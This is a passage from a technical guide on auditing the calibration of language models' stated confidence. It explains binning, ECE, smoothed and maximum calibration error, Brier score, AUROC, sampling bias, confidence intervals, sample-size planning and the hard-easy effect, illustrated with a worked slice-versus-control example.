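Stated confidence clusters on a few values. Dai and Wang asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values covered between 78% and 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 stated 95 in 42% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 in 68%, but only 79% of those answers were right, a gap of 0.21. Those answers contribute about 0.14 (0.68 × 0.21) of Gemini's ECE of 0.15.

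Others have found the same on different tasks. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), Qwen3-32B used eight confidence values when it classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), two models assessed machine translations and gave only multiples of 0.1.

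This clustering weakens the usual argument for equal-count bins. An auditor who put the slice's first 200 answers into four bins of 50 would have to split the 80 answers at 80% confidence across three bins. Because those answers all have the same confidence, their bin assignments, and therefore ECE, would depend on the order of the rows in the file. Equal-width bins avoid this problem, but most of them are empty and the rest may combine answers at 90%, 95% and 99%.

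Grouping answers by their exact stated confidence is often better than binning them. Wang and colleagues define ECE without bins, as the average distance between a confidence c and the probability that an answer with confidence c is right. Bins approximate this when scores rarely repeat. When 80 answers share the value 0.95, the auditor can estimate their accuracy directly, without choosing bin edges or letting errors at neighbouring values cancel. Errors can still cancel among answers at the same value, as with the computer-security questions in the first section. Readers can also use a result such as "of the answers at 95%, 75% were right" more easily than one about a bin from 0.9 to 1.

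The drawback of giving each stated value its own group is that some values are rare. By Dai and Wang's figures, 18 of the 21 values that GPT-5.2 used shared about 15% of its answers. In a set of 400 questions, that would average about three answers per value. If only one answer is stated at 73%, its group has an error of 27 points if the answer is right and 73 if it is wrong, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Each such group has a weight of only 1/400, but a few dozen of them can raise ECE noticeably. A reasonable rule is to keep every value with at least 20 answers in each set as its own group and merge the others with their nearest neighbour. The auditor should apply the rule to the confidences without looking at the grades, and use the resulting groups throughout the audit.

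A different scale can reduce the clustering. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 0 to 20, the difference between equal-width and equal-count ECE for GPT-5.2 shrank from 0.031 to 0.006, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better in all seven models tested. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 made the answers cluster even closer to the top. An auditor who wants to know what users see on a percentage scale should still ask for percentages, but could include the 0-to-20 scale as one of the alternative wordings.

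The overconfidence gap is harder to interpret when a model's stated confidence is almost always near the maximum. Before its training, the small model in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its trivia answers and got 57.2% right. If a model states 95% confidence on every answer, the difference in gap between slice and control is the difference in their accuracies, and the confidence part of any rise in the gap after fine-tuning will be close to zero. The auditor should therefore look at the distribution of stated values in each set before interpreting any measure.

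### Drawing a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots accuracy on the vertical axis against stated confidence on the horizontal axis, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. Each point represents a group of answers, and its vertical distance from the diagonal is the group's error. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes a bar version in which each bar's height is the accuracy in that bin and a line shows its distance from the average prediction.

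Before fine-tuning, the slice's first point lies on the diagonal at 60% stated confidence, the second is 5 percentage points below it at 80%, and the third is 10 below it at 95%. After fine-tuning, the first point is still on the diagonal, but the other two are 10 and 20 percentage points below it. Accuracy now rises only from 60% to 75% across the three points, so higher stated confidence is weaker evidence that the answer is right than it was before. In the benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a nearly flat curve, while Claude Opus 4.6 stayed close to the diagonal.

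Readers give every point in the diagram the same visual weight, while ECE weights each point by its number of answers. A large dip at 40% may come from only five answers. The auditor should print the count beside each point or scale the points by it, and plot the slice and the control set in one diagram, using the same groups for both.

### Smoothed and maximum calibration error

Smoothed ECE, or smECE, replaces bins with a moving average. At each confidence level t, it averages grade minus confidence over all the answers, giving more weight to answers whose confidence is close to t. It then averages the absolute values of these results across all confidence levels, giving more weight to levels with more answers. An answer at 0.801 therefore has almost the same influence as one at 0.799, even if a bin edge would separate them.

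The weights follow a bell curve, so the result depends mainly on the curve's width instead of the number of bins. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the method sets this width automatically by searching for the value that equals the resulting smECE. Near 0 and 1, the method reflects the curve back into the scale so that no weight falls outside it.

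In the worked example, smECE equals ECE for all four sets. On the control before fine-tuning, the underconfident answers at 60% and the overconfident ones at 95% are too far apart for smoothing to mix them, and the other three sets have no opposite errors to cancel. The two measures can differ on real data. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a ten-bin ECE of 0.069 and an smECE of 0.059, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.086 and 0.115. Reliability diagrams can also be smoothed, and *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) found that a smoothed diagram mostly agreed with the binned one. smECE is a good check on ECE when a model states many different confidence values, but it adds little when the model uses only five.

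Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the error of the worst bin:

MCE = max over non-empty bins of |conf(b) − acc(b)|

The calibration error rises from 0.10 to 0.20 on the slice and stays at 0.05 on the control. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is useful when someone will act on one range of confidence, for example by accepting every answer above 90% confidence without review.

The clinical audit by Roy and colleagues shows how far MCE and ECE can diverge. They computed both for 1,248 patient groups, made by dividing the synthetic patients of 16 disease models by characteristics such as insurance, income and age. Mean ECE was 0.069 with equal-width bins and 0.076 with equal-count bins, and the two versions ranked the characteristics almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.96). Mean MCE was 0.341, about five times as high, and its ranking matched ECE's less closely (a correlation of 0.65).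 Roy and colleagues conclude that an audit with ECE alone can understate the worst error and sometimes point to the wrong characteristic. They recommend reporting both where doctors use the predicted probability itself, such as the risk of dying in hospital.

Some of that divergence is probably noise. The median group had 308 patients and the smallest had 30, each split into ten bins, so many bins must have held only a few patients. A bin with a single patient at 70% risk has an error of at least 30 points whatever the outcome, and because MCE is the largest error in any bin, such bins often determine it. An auditor who reports MCE should first set a minimum bin size, and should also report the number of answers in the worst bin.

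### The Brier score and AUROC

Neither the gap nor ECE measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score does so in part. It is

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

and when the auditor groups answers by exact stated value, it splits into two parts:

Brier = Σ (n_b/N) × (conf(b) − acc(b))² + Σ (n_b/N) × acc(b) × (1 − acc(b))

The first part is calibration error computed with squared differences instead of absolute ones. The second part is the score that would remain if you replaced each stated confidence with the accuracy of the answers given with that confidence. It is low when the answers at each confidence level are almost all right or almost all wrong.

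| Measure | Slice before | Slice after | Control before | Control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1790 | 0.2265 | 0.1470 | 0.1490 |
| Calibration part | 0.0050 | 0.0270 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The slice's Brier score rose by 0.0475, and less than half of that (0.022) came from calibration. The rest came from lower accuracy and from confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones less well. A Brier score alone would therefore be a poor measure of overconfidence. It also can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, because it has no sign.

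A model cannot get a good Brier score by stating a confidence near its overall accuracy on every question. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, stated confidence stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%. It had the lowest ECE of the signals in the 842-question comparison discussed above, but a worse Brier score (0.171) than the probe (0.152) or agreement between repeated answers (0.147). The two measures can also rank models differently. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.149 against 0.183) but a worse ECE (0.141 against 0.110).

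Brier scores can mislead on very hard sets. *Beyond the Final Layer* warns that a model with uniformly low confidence on mostly wrong answers gets a good Brier score even when its ECE is poor. It advises against interpreting any calibration metric where accuracy is at or below chance.

AUROC measures only how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. On the slice it fell from 0.63 to 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so the fine-tuned model's confidence is both too high and nearly uninformative. Simply lowering the confidence scores would not make them more informative.

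When a model uses few distinct confidence values, many pairs of right and wrong answers tie because both answers have the same confidence. On the slice, the share of tied pairs rises from 33% to 44% after fine-tuning, which pulls AUROC towards 0.5. Other ranking measures are more sensitive to ties. Merdjanovska and colleagues studied the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which tracks accuracy as a system discards its least confident answers. With few distinct values, the curve has only a few known points, and changing how researchers connected them moved agreement between samples from the best-ranked method to the worst.

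### What to report

Ferrer argues for replacing ECE with a measure based on the Brier score or a similar scoring rule. The calibration part of a Brier score shows how much better the predictions could be, which an ECE of 0.10 does not. On the slice, that part makes up 3% of the score before fine-tuning and 12% afterwards. Ferrer also sees no reason to prefer a system with a lower calibration error to one with a better overall score.

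This argument is persuasive for choosing between systems, but a slice comparison has a narrower purpose. It tests whether people who take a model's "95%" at face value will be misled more often on one kind of question, and in which direction. The overconfidence gap measures this in percentage points, needs no bins and can be split into mean confidence and accuracy. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the gap, but ECE can detect them. The signed gap should be the main result, with ECE from the same groups beside it. A second line should report AUROC and the Brier score for readers who want to use the confidences to sort answers.

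For the example, the auditor would report in the main line that the gap rose from +6 to +15 points on the slice and from +1 to +2 on the control, a difference-in-differences of +8 points (+5 from confidence and +3 from accuracy). The same line would report that ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.15 on the slice and fell from 0.03 to 0.02 on the control. The registered plan should name the gap as the main measure and fix the rule for grouping answers. The auditor should also publish the number of answers and the number right at each stated value, as in the worked example. Readers can use those twelve pairs of counts to recompute every measure in this section with any bins they prefer.

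## Sample size, bias and confidence intervals

Suppose a model states 80% confidence in each of 20 answers, and each answer has an 80% chance of being right. The model will get 16 right on average, but 14 or 18 would not be unusual. Either result puts measured accuracy 10 points away from stated confidence. The overconfidence gap is +10 points for 14 right and −10 for 18, so these errors cancel over many audits. ECE takes absolute values, so both results count as an error of 0.10. Estimated ECE is therefore above zero on average even for a perfectly calibrated model, and it is higher for smaller question sets.

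### How much error chance adds

Take a bin of m answers in which true accuracy and mean confidence are both p. Measured accuracy varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). If this variation roughly follows a normal curve, its average absolute size is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation:

expected error in the bin ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/m)

With N questions in B equal bins, m is N/B. At 80% accuracy, p(1 − p) is 0.16, and a perfectly calibrated model with ten equal bins would show these values on average:

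| Questions | Expected ECE |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.07 |
| 400 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

A slice of 100 questions would therefore look about 7 points worse than a control of 1,000, with no miscalibration in either.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) simulated a million test sets of 200 answers each from a perfectly calibrated model with the confidence distribution of a real image classifier. They computed calibration error with 15 equal-width bins, taking the square root of the average squared error instead of the average absolute error. The estimates were consistently well above zero, even though the model's true calibration error was zero.

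Fewer groups reduce the bias, and so do confidences near 100%, where p(1 − p) is small. For the three confidence levels in the previous section's worked example, the formula gives an expected ECE of 0.034 on the slice before fine-tuning, 0.031 after it, and 0.024 on the control. The control's measured ECE was 0.03 before fine-tuning and 0.02 after it, an apparent improvement that chance could easily produce.

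The bias is also smaller when the model is miscalibrated. If a bin's true error is twice the standard deviation of its measured accuracy, chance rarely reverses the sign of the error, so high and low deviations mostly cancel. Chance then adds about 0.02 standard deviations, compared with 0.8 when the true error is zero. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, derive the same pattern from an approximation to ECE. The estimated ECE falls as the test set grows, and it falls fastest when the true error is small.

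### Error that coarse bins hide

Coarse bins can make expected calibration error (ECE) too low, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Adding questions doesn't correct this.

Futami and Fujisawa (2024) bound both effects in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*. With B bins and N questions, their bound on the bias from chance grows as √(B/N). Their bound on the error hidden by equal-width bins shrinks as 1/B, provided that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence. The sum of the two bounds is smallest when the number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of questions, so eight times as many questions justify only twice as many bins. Because the two biases have opposite signs, binned ECE can be above or below the true error.

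In an audit of a few hundred questions, the upward bias from chance is usually larger than the downward bias from binning, especially if the model is nearly calibrated. With 10,000 questions in ten bins, chance adds only about 0.01 to the measured calibration error, and the larger concern is the error missed when overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. Grouping answers by exact stated value avoids most of this cancellation.

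### The skin-lesion study

In *Towards Unraveling Calibration Biases in Medical Image Analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) nearly reported a calibration disparity that came from sample size. They trained image classifiers to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions, using a Brazilian dataset with about 20 times as many light-skinned as dark-skinned cases. Over 25 training and test splits, the classifiers told the two kinds of lesion apart about equally well in both groups, but several calibration measures looked worse for dark-skinned patients.

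The researchers then drew random subsets of the light-skinned test cases, each as large as the dark-skinned group. With equal sizes, the differences disappeared.

Smaller samples also make real differences harder to detect, so this alone did not prove that the original result was spurious. Ricci Lara and colleagues therefore compared the full light-skinned test set with a subset of itself. Most calibration measures differed significantly between the two, even though the model and the type of patient were the same.

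The researchers also built a synthetic dataset of a million cases with known true probabilities. ECE, maximum calibration error and a version of ECE with equal-count bins all rose as the test set shrank. The effect was clearest for a perfectly calibrated model and weakened as they made the model worse. Measures based on the Brier score and a similar scoring rule barely changed with sample size. For these measures, the researchers fitted a correction to the probabilities on separate validation data and recorded how much it improved the score on the test data.

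The study shows that the original comparison gave no good evidence of a difference in the classifiers' calibration between the two groups. However, there were too few dark-skinned cases to rule out a moderate difference.

### Whether differences in ECE escape the bias

The bias in ECE might cancel in a slice comparison, which measures a difference. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the calibration of models' token confidence with that of people who read the models' explanations and estimated whether the answers were right. They acknowledge that ECE can underestimate the true error, but consider this unimportant because they were interested in differences.

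Their main conclusion probably still holds. People were much worse calibrated than the models, and chance inflates a small ECE more than a large one, so this bias would make the difference look smaller than it was. But their argument covers only underestimation of the difference, and it doesn't apply to slice comparisons in general.

The bias cancels if both ECEs come from the same number of answers, with similar confidences and similar true errors. It doesn't cancel when the sizes differ, as in the skin-lesion study, and it may not cancel even when they are equal, because fine-tuning may change the true error. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on 200 slice questions and fine-tuning makes it overconfident by 15 points in each of ten equal bins. If p(1 − p) stays near 0.16, expected ECE rises from about 0.07 to 0.15, so the measured rise is about 0.08 when the true rise is 0.15. Gruber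 and Buettner found a similar problem when they recalibrated image classifiers. The measured improvement in ECE depended on the size of the test set, even though they used the same test set before and after.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It tested calibration estimators on tasks where the true error was known. Estimators that reuse the test answers were better at ranking eight models on the same test set by absolute calibration error than the less biased method it proposes. A shared bias does little harm to a ranking, though it can still distort the size of a difference.

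Sampling bias distorts before-and-after comparisons less when errors are squared. In a bin of m answers with a single stated confidence, chance adds p(1 − p)/m to the squared error on average, where p is the true accuracy, however far p is from the stated confidence. This addition nearly cancels in the comparison if the number of answers stays the same and accuracy changes little. Taking the square root afterwards makes the bias depend on the true error, so it no longer cancels when that error changes.

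### Matching sizes and correcting the estimate

The simplest remedy is the one from the skin-lesion study. With 200 slice questions and 400 control questions, the auditor would:

1. draw 200 control questions at random, without replacement;
2. compute ECE on them with the same groups as for the slice;
3. repeat this 1,000 times and average the results;
4. compare the slice's ECE with that average.

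In a before-and-after audit, each draw should use the same questions in both runs. This makes the bias similar in the two runs but does not remove it, and differences in true error or in the spread of confidence can still distort the comparison. The variation between draws is not a confidence interval, because every draw comes from the same 400 questions.

A debiased estimator subtracts the expected contribution of chance. For squared error, with answers grouped by exact confidence, the corrected error in group b is

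(conf(b) − acc(b))² − acc(b) × (1 − acc(b))/(n_b − 1)

Another way to see the correction is to write the squared error as an average of products. Each answer has a residual, its grade minus its confidence, and squaring the average residual multiplies every residual by every other one and by itself. The products of a residual with itself are never negative, so they push the total up even in a calibrated model. The estimator leaves them out. Applied to the worked example, it gives:

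| Squared calibration error | Slice before | Slice after | Control before | Control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.0050 | 0.0270 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 |
| Debiased | 0.0022 | 0.0237 | 0.0003 | −0.0002 |

Chance would be expected to add more than half of the slice's initial squared error. The negative value on the control is normal because the estimator averages zero under perfect calibration, and the auditor should not round it up to zero before averaging or subtracting. The difference-in-differences changes only from 0.0225 to 0.0221 because the number of questions in each set stayed the same.

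Roelofs and colleagues compared two ways to estimate the square root of the squared calibration error. One was a debiased estimator from 2012, and the other was ECESweep, their own rule for choosing the number of bins. The debiased estimator was less biased for perfectly calibrated models, while ECESweep was less biased for miscalibrated ones. An auditor who doesn't know whether a model is calibrated therefore has no obvious reason to prefer either.

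Cross-fitting avoids the bias by using different answers to find an error and to measure it. The method of Berta and colleagues divides the answers into five parts. It learns from four of them how accuracy depends on stated confidence, then predicts whether each confidence in the fifth is too high or too low. For each answer in the fifth part, it records confidence minus grade if the prediction was "too high" and grade minus confidence if it was "too low". It repeats this with each part held out once and averages the results to get the estimate. Wrong predictions lower the estimate on average, so chance does not inflate it, and its expected value is no higher than the true error.

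Berta and colleagues tested estimators on predictions with two possible outcomes. Most estimators that reused the same answers were too high in 69% to 98% of trials, while the cross-fitted versions were too high in 13% to 34%. The main cross-fitted version typically recovered 84% of the true absolute error. The researchers also prove that no estimator can be unbiased in general, even in a very simple setting.

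### Simulating a calibrated model

An auditor can also leave ECE uncorrected and compare it with the values a perfectly calibrated model would produce. The procedure is:

1. keep every stated confidence as it is;
2. replace each grade with a random one, so that an answer at 80% is right with probability 0.8;
3. compute ECE with the original groups;
4. repeat 10,000 times and count how often the simulated ECE is at least as large as the real one.

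For the slice before fine-tuning, the simulated values average 0.034 and reach the observed 0.06 about 8% of the time. After fine-tuning, they almost never reach 0.15.

The same simulation works with other measures, and the choice matters. A gap of at least 6 points in either direction occurs in between 2% and 3% of simulations, because the gap concentrates on errors that share a direction. At the 95% level, the model got 12 of 80 slice answers wrong where 4 would be expected. A calibrated model would make 12 or more such errors about 0.06% of the time. The slice was therefore miscalibrated before fine-tuning, but ECE mixed the clear error at 95% with the noise at lower levels. (The control's 16 errors in 160 answers at 95% have a probability of 0.7%, so that set was probably overconfident there too.)

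Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023) developed *T-Cal*, a formal test of calibration. It computes a debiased calibration error with several bin widths and compares each result with its distribution under perfect calibration. The test is designed for confidences that vary continuously. For a model that states only a few values, they recommend classical tests for discrete predictions, such as comparing the number of right answers at each value with the number expected.

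### Permutation tests

The simulation tests whether one set is calibrated, but it can't show whether the slice is worse than the control, since both may be miscalibrated to the same degree. The auditor can use a permutation test to compare them. In a single-model audit, the auditor pools all 600 answers, randomly relabels 200 as slice and 400 as control, and recomputes the difference in ECE. After 10,000 rounds, the p-value is the share of shuffled differences at least as large as the real one. The shuffled sets keep the original sizes, so the shuffled differences also include the bias from unequal sizes.

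A permutation test for a difference-in-differences shuffles the domain and control labels across questions, keeping each question's before and after answers together. Shuffling the before and after runs within each question would instead test whether fine-tuning changed anything.

A small p-value indicates that the labels matter, but it doesn't identify the reason. If the model states higher confidence on the control, or finds it easier, shuffling mixes two different populations and can produce a small p-value even when both sets are perfectly calibrated. Comparing answers at equal stated confidence, which the next section covers, addresses part of this problem.

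### Resampling questions

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary with another sample of questions, by resampling the ones the auditor has. In a before-and-after audit, it should be paired:

1. draw 200 slice questions with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all;
2. draw 400 control questions in the same way;
3. for every drawn question, take its confidence and grade from both runs;
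4. compute the difference-in-differences;
5. repeat 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

Pairing matters because a question that is hard for the original model is usually hard for the fine-tuned one. Resampling the two runs separately would ignore this correlation and make the interval too wide. When several questions share a template or a source passage, the auditor should resample whole groups. If the auditor used a sample of human-checked answers to correct the automatic grades, each round should also resample those checks and recompute the correction.

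The paired bootstrap works well for the overconfidence gap because the gap is a simple average, but it is misleading for ECE when the true ECE is near zero. The observed bin errors already contain chance deviations, and resampling keeps these and adds new ones. For a perfectly calibrated model, whose true ECE is zero, measured ECE averages 0.07 and bootstrap ECE about 0.10 with 200 questions and ten equal bins. Since no resampled ECE can be negative, the interval will hardly ever reach zero.

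Calibration researchers often use resampling to compute error bars, as in Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), *Evaluating model calibration in classification*. In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested bootstrap intervals on simulated sets of 100 predictions. When the true calibration error was small, the intervals contained it much less often than the intended 90% of the time.

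Sun and colleagues propose an interval for the square root of the squared calibration error. It starts from a debiased estimate and accounts for this estimate varying differently when the true error is zero. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the estimate was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration, while the new interval ran from 0 to 8.3%.

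On 100 business-ethics questions, the stated confidence of four small language models had an ordinary ECE, with 20 bins, of 37.3%, 13.9%, 9.0% and 7.2%. Only the first model was significantly miscalibrated, but the other three may still be badly calibrated, because 100 questions are too few to rule that out. The theory behind the confidence interval also assumes that confidences cover the whole range smoothly, which stated confidences seldom do.

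### Intervals for the worked example

If the questions are independent, an auditor can calculate the standard error of the gap, G, without resampling. Each question's item score is its stated confidence minus its grade. The variance of the item scores is the Brier score minus G². The standard error is the square root of the quotient of that variance and N, the number of questions.

| Set | Questions | G | Variance of item scores | Standard error |
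|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice before | 200 | +0.06 | 0.175 | 0.030 |
| Slice after | 200 | +0.15 | 0.204 | 0.032 |
| Control before | 400 | +0.01 | 0.147 | 0.019 |
| Control after | 400 | +0.02 | 0.149 | 0.019 |

The difference-in-differences is 0.08. If the auditor treats the four measurements as independent, its standard error is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 0.051. The 95% interval is then 0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.051, from −0.02 to 0.18, so the data would be consistent with no effect specific to the slice.

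But both runs used the same questions. If v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the item scores before and after, and r is their correlation across questions, the variance of a set's change in G is

(v₁ + v₂ − 2r√(v₁v₂))/N

With r = 0.7, the standard error is 0.024 for the slice's change and 0.015 for the control's, which combine to 0.028. The interval around the same 0.08 estimate now runs from 0.025 to 0.135. This excludes zero, but effects of 3 and 13 points both remain plausible.

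The auditor cannot recover r from the published counts at each confidence level, so the results file should also contain each question's confidence and grade in both runs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that accounting for shared questions reduced the number of questions needed to compare accuracies by a median factor of 2.15, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. Two versions of one model will probably agree more than two different models do, so 0.7 is a reasonable guess for r when planning, but the reported interval must use the measured value.

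These intervals cover only the choice of questions. Another fine-tuning run or another wording of the prompt could move the result further.

### How many questions to collect

Planning starts from the smallest difference D that would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level in a single-model comparison, each set needs about

N = 16 × v/D²

questions, where v is the variance of the item scores. For a difference-in-differences on the same questions, replace v with 2v(1 − r). The worked example suggests a v of about 0.17, which gives:

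| True difference | One model, two sets | Before and after, independent runs | Before and after, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,070 per set | 2,140 per set | 640 per set |
| 8 points | 420 | 830 | 250 |
| 10 points | 270 | 530 | 160 |
| 15 points | 120 | 240 | 70 |

The drug-interaction audit has 400 questions per list, so it can reliably detect a difference of about 8 points. But its plan requires the measured difference to be at least 10 points. If the true difference is exactly 10, the measured one will fall short half the time. The audit has an 80% chance of meeting that requirement only if the true difference is about 12.5 points.

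When slice questions are scarce, a larger control set helps a little. With 200 slice questions, going from 200 to 400 control questions cuts the standard error of the difference by 13%, and even an unlimited control set would cut it by only 29%.

Two mistakes can make a planned sample too small. The first, which Kotawala warns against, is to take the sample size from a calculator for independent groups and multiply it by 1 − r. In an example with accuracies of 65% and 60%, three of the five formulas and tools tested gave 515 questions this way, when the right number was 1,028. The second is to count related questions as independent. On another leaderboard, the benchmark was too small to separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten. That number rose to six when Kotawala allowed for correlated results on questions in the same subject.

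Interpreting ECE itself requires more questions. With ten equal bins and 80% accuracy, an auditor needs about 2,500 questions per set to keep the contribution of chance to ECE below 0.02.

### Why AUROC depends on the number of errors

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, so its precision depends mainly on the size of the smaller group, which is usually the errors. If a model gets 190 of 200 questions right, there are 1,900 pairs, but they all involve the same ten wrong answers. Moving one of those ten answers from the lowest confidence to the highest can change AUROC by 0.10. In the trivia study with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, each model made fewer than ten errors, so a single wrong answer could have changed either figure noticeably.

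If confidence carries no information and there are no ties, the standard error of AUROC is

√((R + W + 1)/(12 × R × W))

where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers. With 190 right and 10 wrong, it is 0.09. The slice in the worked example had 48 errors before fine-tuning and 56 after, which gives about 0.05 for each run. Its fall in AUROC from 0.63 to 0.55 is therefore within the range of chance if the runs are independent, and pairing by question would be needed to say more.

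When errors are few, the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.29/√W, where W is the number of errors, so 50 errors give a standard error of about 0.04. Getting 50 errors takes 200 questions if the model is 75% accurate and 1,000 if it is 95% accurate. An auditor who plans to compare AUROCs should set a minimum number of errors for each set and run a small pilot on spare questions to estimate how many questions each set needs.

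## Separating overconfidence from difficulty and selection

A slice can look more overconfident than its control simply because its questions are harder. Suppose a model follows one rule on every topic:

stated confidence = 0.5 + 0.45 × true chance of being right

The model answers 85% of the control questions correctly, and its stated confidence averages 88%, a gap of +3 points. On the domain slice, it answers 55% correctly and its stated confidence averages 75%, a gap of +20 points. The two gaps differ by 16.5 points before rounding, well above the 10-point threshold in the drug-interaction plan, even though the model treats both topics identically. Adding questions wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate of the same difference more precise.

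If the overconfidence gap is 0.5 − 0.55 × accuracy, each 10-point drop in accuracy adds 5.5 points to the gap, and the model becomes underconfident once its accuracy exceeds 91%. Ranking topics by their overconfidence gaps would then be the same as ranking them by difficulty.

### The hard-easy effect

This is the hard-easy effect that psychologists found in people, and the simplest explanation for it doesn't assume that hard questions are special. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise, following work on human judgment by Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) and others. Difficulty lowers accuracy directly, but it lowers confidence only as far as the person or model notices that the question is hard.

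A model that can't tell hard questions from easy ones might state 70% confidence on every question. If it answers 55% of the hard half of a test correctly and 85% of the easy half, it is perfectly calibrated over the whole test. An auditor who separates the halves will find it overconfident by 15 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 15 on the easy ones. If the model had some sense of difficulty, it might state 62.5% on the hard half and 77.5% on the easy half, which would halve both gaps. Its estimates would still be closer to the average than its actual accuracies are, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

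The rule at the start of this section combines this insensitivity with a general tendency to overstate confidence. On questions of medium difficulty, where accuracy is 70%, it gives a confidence of 81.5%, so the model is 11.5 points overconfident. Subtracting the control set's gap removes this general overconfidence, but not the effect of insensitivity whenever the two sets differ in difficulty.

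### Questions that vary only in difficulty

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues gave eleven models six sets of questions. Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. All except the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were much easier for them. This looks like a hard-easy effect, but logic puzzles also differ from science trivia in ways other than difficulty.

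LifeEval, their own set of life-expectancy questions, varies only difficulty. The model guesses a person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the true probability from US Social Security life tables, so their accuracy figures contain no sampling noise. They defined difficulty as 1 minus the highest probability any guess could achieve.

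| Margin allowed | Stated confidence | True probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |
| 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

From the hardest questions to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 points and stated confidence by only 46.

The researchers also regressed each model's overconfidence on difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as accuracy when questions get harder, and a coefficient of 1 means that it doesn't fall at all. The rule above has a coefficient of 0.55. The coefficient averaged 0.732 across six chat models and 0.168 across five reasoning models. If these coefficients applied to a slice 30 points less accurate than its control, difficulty alone would make the slice look more overconfident by 22 points for the average chat model and 5 points for the average reasoning model.

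The coefficient varied widely between models. It was 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence therefore barely changed with difficulty. The labels "chat" and "reasoning" don't fully explain the variation, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, classed as a chat model in the study, had a lower coefficient (0.192) than Claude Sonnet 4 (0.327). The researchers told the chat models to reason step by step too, so the prompt doesn't explain the contrast between chat and reasoning models either.

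LifeEval is unusual because its difficulty is clear from the question. Guessing within 1 year is obviously harder than guessing within 20, whereas a question about an obscure drug interaction may look no harder than any other. The models may also have seen the life tables in training. Reasoning models could be doing well on LifeEval because they can work out the odds, which would not help them judge whether they remember a fact correctly.

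### Results from newer models

The newest models in the LifeEval study date from the first half of 2025, several generations ago. Later evidence from other tests doesn't settle whether the effect has faded. As described earlier, Qwen3-8B's confidence fell much less than its accuracy on a harder mathematics test, even after training for calibration. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reviews research in which larger models showed the human pattern and smaller ones were overconfident throughout. It also cites a study in which longer reasoning made overconfidence worse.

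Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say yes or no to whether they could answer each question. Because the responses were yes or no, the results don't give an overconfidence gap in percentage points. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones looked hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. These shared judgments of difficulty matched actual performance mostly on questions that every model got right or every model got wrong. On the rest, confidence and performance were largely unrelated.

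Moran and Whiting examined the replies behind the apparent exception in mathematics and found that reasoning models tried to solve the problem first when asked about their confidence. This may also explain part of the reasoning models' advantage on LifeEval. A reasoning model's confidence may not adjust to difficulty as well on an auditor's factual slice as it did on LifeEval.

### Questions kept because models failed them

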